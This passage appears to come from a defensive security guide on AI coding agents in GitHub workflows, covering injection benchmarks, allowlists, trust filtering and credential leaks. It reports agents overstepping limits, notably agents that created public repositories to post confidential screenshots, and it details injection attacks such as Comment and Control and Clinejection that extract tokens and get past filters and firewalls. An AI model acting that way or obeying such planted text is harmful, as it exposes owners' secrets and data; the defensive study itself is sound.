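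The researchers then tested defences against nine attacks on pull request reviews, all of which worked without any defence. Configuring the workflow not to leave the job token in a file on the runner stopped three attacks without making the agent less useful. When the workflow also restricted tools and removed Markdown files, the format of the guidance files, only two attacks succeeded. One got a bad change past the reviewer, and the other ran up the model bill. This combination also broke one of five legitimate tasks. Refusing to run for outsiders stopped all nine attacks, but that defence doesn't suit a triage agent, whose job is to answer outsiders.

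Five runs per attack are too few to establish a low success rate. The researchers calculate that zero successes in five is compatible with a true rate as high as 43%. The newest models were also released after these tests, so the table is better evidence about the two routes than about current products.

### What current models resist

The most recent comparison across companies is *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent leaks data or does other damage. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error range from about two to four percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. The results do not include GPT-6.2 Astra,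 which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers, so the OpenAI figure is for the previous model.

Resistance has improved quickly. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 33.3% of cases. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI also reported in October that GPT-6 Sol had scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection (attacks in outside material), which implies a failure rate of about 2.9%. The model scored 99.99% against direct attacks, but indirect attacks are the threat to an agent that reads issues written by strangers.

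Figures for coding tend to be lower. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% on coding tasks for adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model they target, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

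A test in which every attack fails shows only that the agent resisted the attacks tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Claude Code in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's approval. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed a new attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials. Rehberger's web page was designed so that the agent would run the attacker's code as part of its own troubleshooting. The page didn't tell the agent to do anything harmful, so a scanner looking for planted instructions would have found nothing.

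### Why repeated attempts matter

A low success rate per attempt protects an owner only if attackers make few attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
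| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Each attempt against the triage agent requires the attacker to open one new issue.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for an older model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% and 99%. The results probably differ because attacks succeed easily in some situations and never in others, so repeating a failed attack often achieves nothing. Newer models do much better on Gray Swan's tests. Attacks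 on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every injection test it includes.

An attacker who doesn't care which projects they compromise can target many projects once each. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, targeting 1,000 projects would compromise ten of them on average, and no owner would see more than one suspicious issue.

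David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. This should catch people who experiment on the live project, but it could miss those who practise elsewhere. A public project's workflow file is usually visible to everyone, so an attacker can copy it into a private repository, connect the same model and refine the attack there, much as Isbarov and colleagues did in their temporary repositories. The owner might then see no failed attempts before the successful one.

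## Limiting what the agent reads

A model cannot reliably distinguish a stranger's text from its operator's instructions, so an owner may prefer to keep some strangers' text away from it. A network allowlist restricts the agent to listed sites. A trust filter hides repository content from the agent if it was written by people the project has no reason to trust. Software outside the model enforces both limits, so they apply whatever the model outputs.

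### How a network allowlist works

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the tool redirects the container's web traffic to a proxy, a program in a separate container that makes requests on the agent's behalf. The proxy fetches a page only if its domain is on the list of allowed domains. The setup process drops its permission to change the redirection before it launches the agent.

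The proxy normally checks only the domain, and listing a domain also admits all its subdomains. GitHub's *Network Permissions* explains that to permit particular addresses within a site, an owner must turn on an option that lets the firewall inspect encrypted traffic. Before the agent reads issues and comments, software replaces links to unlisted domains with the word "redacted", which also keeps the agent from repeating a stranger's link in its reply.

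### Default access in GitHub's and OpenAI's agents

GitHub and OpenAI chose quite different defaults. In the table, Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's hosted coding agent. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers or on a developer's own computer.

| Agent | Internet access by default | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Certificates, Ubuntu, common package mirrors and a few other basic services | Add domains or ready-made groups, such as Python's package sites, or cut all access |
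| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts, package registries, container registries and similar download sites | Add domains or single addresses, or turn off the list or the whole firewall |
| Codex in the cloud | Full access for setup scripts, then none for the agent | Choose a preset list, add domains, or open everything |
| Codex on a developer's computer | None for commands, but web search through a stored index | Allow network access, with or without domain rules, or switch to live search |

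Codex in the cloud can work offline because the setup scripts install the project's packages before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends opening only the domains and request types that a task needs. Copilot's default settings leave the package registries open throughout the run. This lets the agent install a package it finds missing halfway through, but it also lets the agent install a package whose name it has invented.

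Even with network access off, Codex on a developer's computer can search an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces exposure to attacks on live pages, but tells developers to treat the results as untrusted. Using stored copies also does not protect the agent from outdated information.

Copilot's firewall has larger gaps. It covers only programs the agent starts through its shell tool, so it misses setup steps and MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools). GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that shows reviewers the address and the command that tried to reach it.

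The firewall also protects a repository only if it is left on. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to set it for all of an organisation's repositories and stop individual projects from adding domains, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). By default, the settings are still chosen separately for each repository.

### What gets through an allowlist

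An allowlist restricts traffic in both directions, but it is probably better at preventing leaks than at blocking bad text. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a developer asks Codex to fix an issue that contains an instruction to run a script, and the script sends the latest commit message to an outside server. If that server isn't on the allowlist, the message isn't sent even though the agent runs the script. Codex can also block every request type except the three meant for reading, which would stop this script too. But page requests can also carry text out, so that setting doesn't prevent every leak.

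A page's domain is weak evidence of who wrote it. OpenAI's preset list of common dependencies includes github.com, where anyone can publish a README. All 237 repositories that copied the invented package "react-codeshift" were on a domain this list allows. Anyone can publish to package registries too.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system for training agents. Its designers wanted agents to repair Go programs without finding the published repair. But the public registry for Go packages, which many allowlists include, serves any later version of the same project, and copies under other owners' names carry the same version tags. The designers concluded that a policy has to fit both the task and the host, so their rules can specify the path and request type as well as the site. They also built an audit mode, which records what a policy would refuse without refusing it. An owner could use a similar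 mode to test a list before enforcing it.

### The measured cost of a restricted environment

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how such restrictions affect agents' performance. The study ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy combined an allowlist of 205 domains, a mostly read-only file system and an account without administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell under the policy, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5), and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%.

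Most of the lost success seems to come from restrictions other than the allowlist. The researchers also tested an intermediate policy that only removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the full policy, average success was 72.5% with no restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the full policy. The allowlist, the read-only file system and the remaining restrictions therefore lowered success by 1.8 points in total. The other seven tasks became impossible, six of them because they required changes to protected folders. The seventh was impossible because of the network rule alone, since it needed a file that only the model-sharing site Hugging Face serves.

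The allowlist caused a lot of wasted effort. Of the 2,051 strict-policy runs with complete records, 500 included at least one network refusal, compared with 283 that included a refusal for missing privileges and 158 that included a file-system refusal. The 500 runs averaged 10.5 network refusals each. The researchers hadn't told the agents about the rules, so the agents had to discover them by failing. In one task, agents looking for a statistics package tried one blocked server after another until they found it in an allowed Ubuntu repository. Telling agents which sites are open would presumably save some of this effort.

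The workarounds also show that a list of allowed domains only loosely controls what an agent reads. Hugging Face was not on the list, but Davidovich and colleagues completed another task by downloading identical model files from copies on GitHub. Such copies help an agent that only needs the file, but they can also expose it to content the owner meant to block by leaving a distrusted site off the list.

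These results are weak evidence about documentation agents, because the tasks used the network mostly for downloads, and a download often has a substitute on an allowed site. An agent that updates a manual may need a vendor's change notes or a forum thread about one error message, and its owner can't list those sites in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about information restrictions in general, noting that agents may legitimately need outside documentation and that a cautious rule can stop them from finishing the task. An owner could allow only the official documentation sites and accept some failures. Opening the whole web would avoid those failures but remove the protection.

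### Trust levels for repository content

An allowlist can't separate a maintainer's comment from a stranger's, because both come from github.com. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes another filter in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which gives each issue, comment, pull request and commit a trust level based on who wrote it and who has endorsed it. The owner sets a minimum level, and the filter removes everything below it from GitHub's tool results before the model sees them.

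| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from a fork; recognised bots; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Items from contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Items from anyone else, including newcomers with no history |
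| Blocked | Items from users on the owner's block list |

An attacker can't get past the filter by rephrasing, because it doesn't check for suspicious wording. The default minimum level is `approved` on public repositories, and private repositories have no automatic filter. An owner can set the minimum to any level except `blocked`. Content from blocked users never gets through, even when the minimum is `none`.

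A maintainer can change the level of an item without changing the minimum. The software applies the adjustments in this order:

1. The author's relationship to the project, or the fact that a maintainer has merged the item, sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on the owner's list of trusted users or bots, the item rises to approved.
3. An approval label, chosen by the owner, raises the item to approved.
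4. An endorsing reaction from a maintainer, such as a thumbs-up, raises it to approved.
5. A disapproving reaction from a maintainer, such as a thumbs-down, lowers it to none unless the owner has chosen another level.
6. If the author is on the block list, the software removes the item regardless of everything above.

Steps 2 to 4 can only raise an item's level, so an item at the "merged" level stays there. Reactions count only if the owner has switched that feature on. GitHub's reference page also describes refusal labels, which lower an item's level to "none" even if its author is trusted or it carries an approval label.

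Suppose the developer in the triage example adds a second agent that writes fixes, sets its minimum to approved and turns on reactions. Five items are waiting in the project:

| Item | How the level changes | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer's comment | Starts at approved | Yes |
| A newcomer's bug report with an approval label | None, then approved | Yes |
| A newcomer's comment that nobody has endorsed | Stays at none | No |
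| A newcomer's comment with a thumbs-up from one maintainer and a thumbs-down from another | None, then approved, then none | No |
| A blocked user's comment with an approval label | Blocked | No |

As GitHub's reference describes it, the software checks whether an item has the approval label, not who applied it. One of GitHub Next's sample configurations uses "triaged" as an approval label. If the triage agent can apply that label itself, a stranger who manipulates the agent could get their own report raised to the level the fixing agent trusts without a maintainer reading it. A label that only people apply avoids this. The reference also has no rule for reports that their authors edit after a maintainer has approved them.

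### The read and write rules behind the levels

The levels are a simplified form of information flow control, which tracks where data comes from and restricts where it can go. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, traces this method to two older security models. Bell–LaPadula keeps secret data from people who are not cleared to receive it, and Biba keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable input.

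In GitHub's version, the agent and every item carry two labels, each of which is a set of tags. The secrecy label *S* records which restricted sources the data came from. The integrity label *I* records how trustworthy it is, and for the agent it represents the minimum the owner has set. The agent can read or write an item only if both conditions in the row hold:

| Operation | Secrecy | Integrity |
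|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an item | *S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent) | *I*(item) ⊇ *I*(agent) |
| The agent writes to an item | *S*(item) ⊇ *S*(agent) | *I*(item) ⊆ *I*(agent) |

The integrity column produces the trust levels if each level keeps the tags of the level below and adds one. The lowest level, none, is the empty set, unapproved is {*u*}, approved is {*u*, *a*} and merged is {*u*, *a*, *m*}. An agent with a minimum of approved has the label {*u*, *a*}. It can read a merged commit, whose label contains both tags, but not a newcomer's comment, whose label is empty. Under the write rule, it could write to places at the approved level or below, but not at the merged level, because its label lacks *m* and its material may never have passed the review required for merging.

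Secrecy works in the opposite direction. An agent needs a private repository's tag to read from that repository, and it can then write only to places with the same tag. A public issue lacks that tag, so the rule would forbid the triage agent from quoting private code there. GitHub currently tracks secrecy labels but does not enforce them.

A small program compares the sets without interpreting the tags. Separate components, called guards, assign the tags. The guard for GitHub, for instance, tags a collaborator's comment as approved. To cover another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, GitHub would need to write a new guard but could leave the comparison program unchanged.

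### Why labels spread

Many systems of this kind let the agent read untrusted material and then lower the agent's label. Everything the agent does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the system may refuse actions that have nothing to do with the material. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the same problem for sensitive data passing between several agents. Their simulation applied a rule that an agent exposed to sensitive material stays marked as sensitive, and used no language model. When 4 of a task's 20 tool calls introduced such material, routing messages through one coordinator instead of connecting agents directly increased the share of affected calls by about five percentage points. Better layouts reduced the spread but couldn't prevent it, so the researchers argue that such systems also need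 a safe way to remove labels.

GitHub's filter mostly avoids this by dropping untrusted items instead of marking the agent that reads them. The drawback is that the agent never gets the information in those items.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that label-based defences have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a test set of office, banking and travel tasks. They consider the comparison unfair because the defended agents had to finish without human help, while the undefended agents could take actions for which a real product would ask permission. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the labels into account when it plans. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data once, so a user can endorse an email containing ten tasks instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without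 human help than FIDES, the earlier system it builds on, and cut the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. An approval label on a bug report saves work in much the same way, provided that a maintainer reads the report.

### The cost for agents that serve strangers

The default minimum would hide most of the reports a triage agent needs, and GitHub's advice on how far to relax the filter is not entirely consistent. Its page on lockdown mode, a related setting that admits only content from people who can change the code, lists issue triage and spam detection among the workflows that can safely turn it off. Elsewhere, GitHub recommends a minimum of `unapproved` for community triage. *Example*, GitHub's guide to automated maintenance, uses that setting for a triage agent and says the agent sees all incoming content, including from untrusted users. But by GitHub's definitions,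 a newcomer with no history ranks at `none`, so `unapproved` would hide that person's first bug report. An owner who wants the agent to read every report has to set the minimum to `none`.

More broadly, the guide sensibly suggests letting the triage agent read widely but do little more than label and comment, while agents that change code read only approved or merged material. A maintainer can pass a stranger's report to those agents by endorsing it. This protects the code better than it protects the triage agent, which still reads hostile text. Maintainers also have to do some of the reading they had hoped to automate.

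Filtering can mislead an agent too. The software removes items without telling the agent, so an agent with the minimum set to approved might search for earlier reports of a bug, receive none and call the bug new, even though five strangers have already reported it. The owner can find the removed items in the run's log, with each author and the reason for removal. GitHub Next suggests starting at approved and adjusting the minimum after reading that log. Filtering also reduces the amount of text the model processes, which lowers the bill on a busy project.

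Scanning text for instructions can hinder an agent even more than ranking the text's authors. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks, 20 of them about managing GitHub repositories, in which the agent has to follow a harmless outside instruction to succeed, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Two filters that scan outside text for attacks, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced task completion to nearly zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. GitHub's filter was not among the ten defences in the study. It would keep a maintainer's instructions, but it would remove a stranger's correct steps for reproducing a bug along with the attacks.

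### If a maintainer's account is compromised

The levels depend on the maintainers' judgement and on their keeping control of their accounts. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter labels the attacker's comments as approved. The attacker could also endorse hostile text posted from other accounts. Raising the minimum level to merged would hide all of these comments, but an attacker who can merge changes could get text past that setting too.

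Once somebody notices, the owner can add the account to the block list, and an organisation can do so for all its workflows through one shared setting. This removes what the account wrote from the agent's input. But approval labels that the attacker put on other people's items would still count until the owner found and removed them. In the meantime, the firewall, the container and the checks on staged writes limit what a manipulated agent can do.

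Outdated comments from honest maintainers can also mislead the agent. A three-year-old comment may recommend a setting the library no longer has, but it still counts as approved, so the triage agent may repeat the advice to the next person who asks.

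## How agents expose tokens

An agent exposes a token when it makes the token readable by someone the owner never meant to have it, even if nobody reads it. Filtering incoming text doesn't stop an agent from publishing a token it already has. The exposure lasts until the token expires or the owner revokes it, so deleting the published text isn't enough. The security company Endor Labs notes that a secret removed from the current code remains in older commits.

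An agent misuses a token when it keeps the token secret but uses it for something the owner did not intend. For example, the triage agent misuses its read token if it quotes private code in a public answer, whereas it exposes the model key if it pastes the key into that answer. The owner has to replace an exposed token because anybody may have a copy, but replacing a misused token helps only if the new one has narrower permissions.

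An agent can also expose tokens to the company that makes it. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, says a researcher caught xAI's Grok Build agent uploading developers' entire repositories to a cloud storage bucket. The researcher had planted an API key and a database password in a configuration file, and both appeared unaltered in the traffic. This was exposure even if outsiders couldn't open the bucket, because the developers had not chosen to give xAI those secrets. Sonar adds that developers often hand over secrets themselves, for example by pasting a failing request, including the key, into a chat to ask what is wrong.

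### Together AI's committed credential

Together AI runs language models on its servers for other companies. On 21 November 2026, it disclosed that one of its coding agents had committed a credential to a public repository called xorl. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the credential gave access to a private store on Hugging Face. The store held samples of customers' prompts, mainly from four days in June and July, that Together AI had collected for testing.

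The company's automated scanning detected the credential and the company reverted the commit, but an intruder had already downloaded the samples. The intruder searched them for credentials to other services and tested whether those worked. Five of the tested credentials were canaries, decoy secrets that alert whoever planted them when somebody tries to use them. They came from an experiment by the security firm Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Dragos put canaries into two million prompts to AI services and they revealed breaches at three providers.

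A single committed credential therefore put at risk any real secrets in customers' prompts. When Together AI published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the intruder had found any. It said it had no reason to believe the data had spread further.

This happened without anyone manipulating the agent. Together AI has since begun checking all pull requests for credentials and moved to narrower-scoped or shorter-lived credentials. The check fits this case best, because the scanner detected the credential once it was public, and the same scan would presumably have caught it before publication. A shorter lifetime would have given the intruder less time, but downloading a set of text samples may not take long.

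### Secrets saved with command approvals

Claude Code normally asks a developer's permission before it runs a shell command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains that the rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the complete command. Any password or token in the command is then saved too, and anyone who commits the file to a public repository exposes it.

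The security firm Apiiro searched public repositories for these files. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets across 1,994 repositories. TechSpot's account of the same research gives about 1,100 affected repositories, out of more than 100,000 that contained the file. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but by either one, no more than about 2% of the repositories with the file had a secret in it. The secrets included database passwords, private keys and administrator logins.

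Published packages have the same problem. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes the security firm Lakera's scan of about 46,500 npm packages. The scan found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files, in 30 packages, contained credentials that worked. That is one file in 13, a higher share than in Apiiro's search, though from a far smaller sample. Only about one in 1,550 of all the packages scanned contained working credentials, but anyone who installs one of those packages receives a copy of the credentials.

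Claude Code guards against committing the file. According to Anthropic's documentation, it adds the file to a list of files for Git, the program that records changes to the code, to ignore. But the list is part of the developer's own Git configuration and isn't copied with the repository, so it may be missing if somebody clones the project on another machine.

Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about who commits the settings files. Apiiro reports that Claude Code often commits them without any action by the user. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said the cases arose when people had created the files by hand and checked them in. Both could be true of different repositories, and at least some people do make the mistake themselves. In a post on ironPeak, a security worker described approving a series of commands after barely glancing at them and later finding database passwords and API keys in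 the committed settings file.

TechSpot reports that two widely used secret scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed the same 215 of the roughly 1,100 exposed secrets. A password in a saved shell command can look different from one in source code. According to Radware's *The New .env*, most teams' scanners also don't yet check guidance files such as CLAUDE.md, where developers sometimes write secrets.

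A better scanner would therefore help, but Claude Code could prevent the problem by removing secrets before it saves a command. A user reported the problem in Claude Code's repository in August 2025, but an automatic rule closed that report and later ones after 60 days without activity. After Apiiro's findings, Cherny said the team was looking into ways to prevent it.

### Internal screenshots in public repositories

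Agents can also publish confidential data without exposing any tokens. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports that the research group Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, across more than 900 repositories. Some showed customers' billing records, and others showed unreleased features.

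These leaks began when developers asked agents to prove that a change to a screen worked, and the agents took screenshots for the reviewer. GitHub accepts image uploads to pull requests only through a browser, but coding agents work from the command line. Some agents got around this by posting the images in a public repository. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, using a test version of the game Minesweeper. When the agent could not attach screenshots from the private repository, it created a public one to hold them.

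The agent misused access that it rightly held. The developer's login allowed the agent to create public repositories, but the agent did so for a purpose the developer had not approved. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where a company's security team is less likely to look. At one manufacturer, the agent ran on an employee's laptop and posted the images outside the company's GitHub organisation, so the security team did not notice.

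The workaround also spread between agents. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved it as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Scanning for tokens would help little, since most of the sensitive material is in pictures and isn't a credential. A login that cannot create public repositories would have prevented the leak in the Minesweeper test.

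### Whether agents leak more often than people

People accidentally published secrets long before coding agents existed. Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reports that public repositories contain more than 500,000 credentials that still work. About 200,000 of them appeared after GitHub turned on push protection by default, a check meant to block changes that contain a recognisable secret. Even if all of Apiiro's 2,539 secrets still worked, they would amount to about 0.5% of that total. The total doesn't show how many of the credentials came from agents, because a leaked key usually looks the same whether a person or an agent committed it.

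According to hackernoobtips' *AI Coding Tools Are Doubling Secret Leak Rates*, a 2026 report by GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, found that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. An older GitGuardian comparison found a leak rate of 6.4% for repositories where GitHub Copilot was active and 4.6% for repositories overall, according to Gus in *AI Agents Don't Understand Secrets. That's Your Problem*.

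These figures don't show that the tools cause leaks, because the commits may differ in other ways, probably including length. Suppose every line of code has the same small chance *q* of containing a secret, whoever writes it. A commit of *n* lines then leaks with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is close to *nq* when *q* is small. Claude Code's commits would need to be only a little over twice the average length to account for the whole gap between 1.5% and 3.2%.

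The developers and projects may differ too. People who build software with an agent may have less experience handling secrets, or may more often connect new applications to paid services that need keys. Whether or not they use an agent, a beginner adding a chatbot to a website has more opportunities to leak a key than someone correcting a manual.

The comparison also makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the figure for all public commits includes those made with Claude Code. If those commits made up a tenth of the total, the rate for the rest would be about 1.3%. A fairer test would give similar developers the same tasks, let only some of them use an agent, and count the leaks.

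The saved approvals are better evidence that agents cause leaks, because Claude Code wrote those secrets into a file that would not otherwise exist. However, they account for only a small number of leaks. The net effect is also uncertain, since some of those developers might have leaked the same passwords in a script anyway.

GitGuardian also cautions that developers stay in control of what they accept, edit and push. That is a reasonable defence of the tools, but it doesn't apply to an agent that runs unattended. The 3.2% rate is a poor estimate for such an agent, because the rate could be higher with nobody checking, or lower if the workflow keeps secrets away from the agent.

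The number of leaks also depends on how much agents write. Endor Labs, citing GitGuardian, reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025. Agents now draft so many of GitHub's pull requests that they could account for a large share of new leaks even if they were as careful as people.

### Five attacks on tokens

An outsider can also steal a token, often by using prompt injection to make an agent reveal it. Researchers published the five attacks in this table between February and April 2026. For each attack, the final column gives one limit that would have stopped it.

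| Target | Entry point | Token in reach | Way out | Sufficient limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Model key and job token | A review comment or the run's log | No shell, and file access only within the project |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Model key | A public comment | Keeping the key outside the agent's environment |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | A file in a pull request | Isolating the agent's commands from programs that hold tokens |
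| Cline's triage agent | Issue title | Model key, and indirectly the project's publishing tokens | Files shared with the release workflow | No shell or editing tools |
| OpenAI's Codex | Name of a branch | The user's GitHub token | Task output or a network request | Passing the branch name as data |

### Comment and Control

Security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed the attacks on Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot agent together on 15 April 2026, under the name Comment and Control. Guan had extended the original Claude attack with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. In the account that ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, Guan points out that the attacker doesn't need a server, because the planted instruction arrives through GitHub and the stolen token leaves the same way.

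Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It put the pull request's title directly into the prompt and gave the agent a shell and all of the workflow's environment variables. In Guan's test, the agent followed an instruction in the title, collected the model key and job token, and reported them as a security finding. The workflow posted that finding as a comment. The tokens also appeared in the run's log, where an owner is less likely to notice them.

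GitHub's default restrictions on pull requests from forks would stop many outsiders from using this route. The attack works only if the repository's owner has lifted those restrictions or the attacker can already create branches in the project.

Anthropic rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and paid a $100 reward. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", expanded its security advice and blocked the one command Guan had used to read the tokens. Guan considers the fix inadequate because other commands can read the same information, and recommends allowing only the few tools a reviewer needs. Guan did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

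Gemini CLI Action, Google's agent for issues and routine coding tasks, included an issue's title, body and comments in its prompt. An attacker who could post on the issue could make the agent publish its own model key there. Google paid $1,337 and, as SecurityWeek reports, added further warnings to the agent's instructions. The agent kept the same tools, so protecting the key still depends on whether the model follows the warnings. If the key had been in a separate container, the agent could not have published it, even if it followed the attacker's instructions.

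The attack on the Copilot agent is the most informative of the three, because GitHub had already added enforced limits and each one had a gap:

- A filter removed tokens from the environment of shell commands, but the commands could still inspect other programs on the machine that held them.
- A secret scanner checked the agent's changes for recognisable tokens, but it missed tokens in an encoded form.
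- A firewall restricted outside connections, but it had to allow github.com, where the agent delivers its work.

This attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot. The maintainer would have seen only a harmless request, because the instructions were in a part of the text that GitHub doesn't display.

GitHub closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then showed that Copilot's code contained a filter meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict access further. Isolating the agent's commands would have closed the first gap. The scanner and the firewall could only catch a token the agent already had.

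The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier used to track a vulnerability. Users running older versions therefore had no official notice that they needed to update.

Newer models might resist Guan's exact text, as the Claude models mostly resisted similar text in tests by Isbarov and colleagues. But Guan's attack on Copilot got past both the model and the software limits, and a better model would not fix the software limits.

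### Clinejection and the unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a Claude agent to triage new issues, in a setup much like the invented example. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title into the prompt and gave the agent a shell, editing tools and web access. In *Clinejection*, Khan reports that when he tested a copy of the workflow with Claude Opus 4.5, text planted in the issue's title made the agent install and run outside code in every attempt.

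The maintainers had restricted the job token, and the only other secret the agent could access directly was the model key. The tokens for publishing Cline were used by a different workflow, which released a test version every night.

The two workflows still shared a cache, where GitHub Actions keeps files between runs to save time. An attacker who controlled the triage run could replace cached files that the nightly workflow would later use. The attacker's code would then run in the workflow that held the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the main version of Cline, because two of the marketplaces link a token to the publisher instead of to one product, and on npm the nightly and main versions shared a package.

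Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, but got no substantive reply. Khan published the details on 9 February. The same day, Cline removed the triage workflow and stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows. It then announced that it had replaced all its publishing tokens, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

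On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except for an added script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer developers may have been affected, since one machine or automated system can download a package many times. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), judged the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service.

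The attacker probably stole the token through the triage agent, but this is not certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before the disclosure and used the same weakness to steal the secrets. Khan had seen signs of cache tampering in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether the attacker had got in through the triage agent. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

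If the attack came through the triage agent, denying the agent a shell and editing tools would have stopped the attack at the first step. Khan recommends limiting the agent to reading files and a few necessary GitHub operations. Keeping the cache out of the release workflow would have protected the publishing tokens but not the model key. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but this did not prevent the unauthorised one because anyone with the npm token could publish outside Cline's workflow.

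Plate recommends that projects switch from stored publishing tokens to trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from an approved workflow. The attacker used a token that Cline thought it had revoked eight days earlier. A credential that expired at the end of each run would have been useless by then.

### The Codex branch-name flaw

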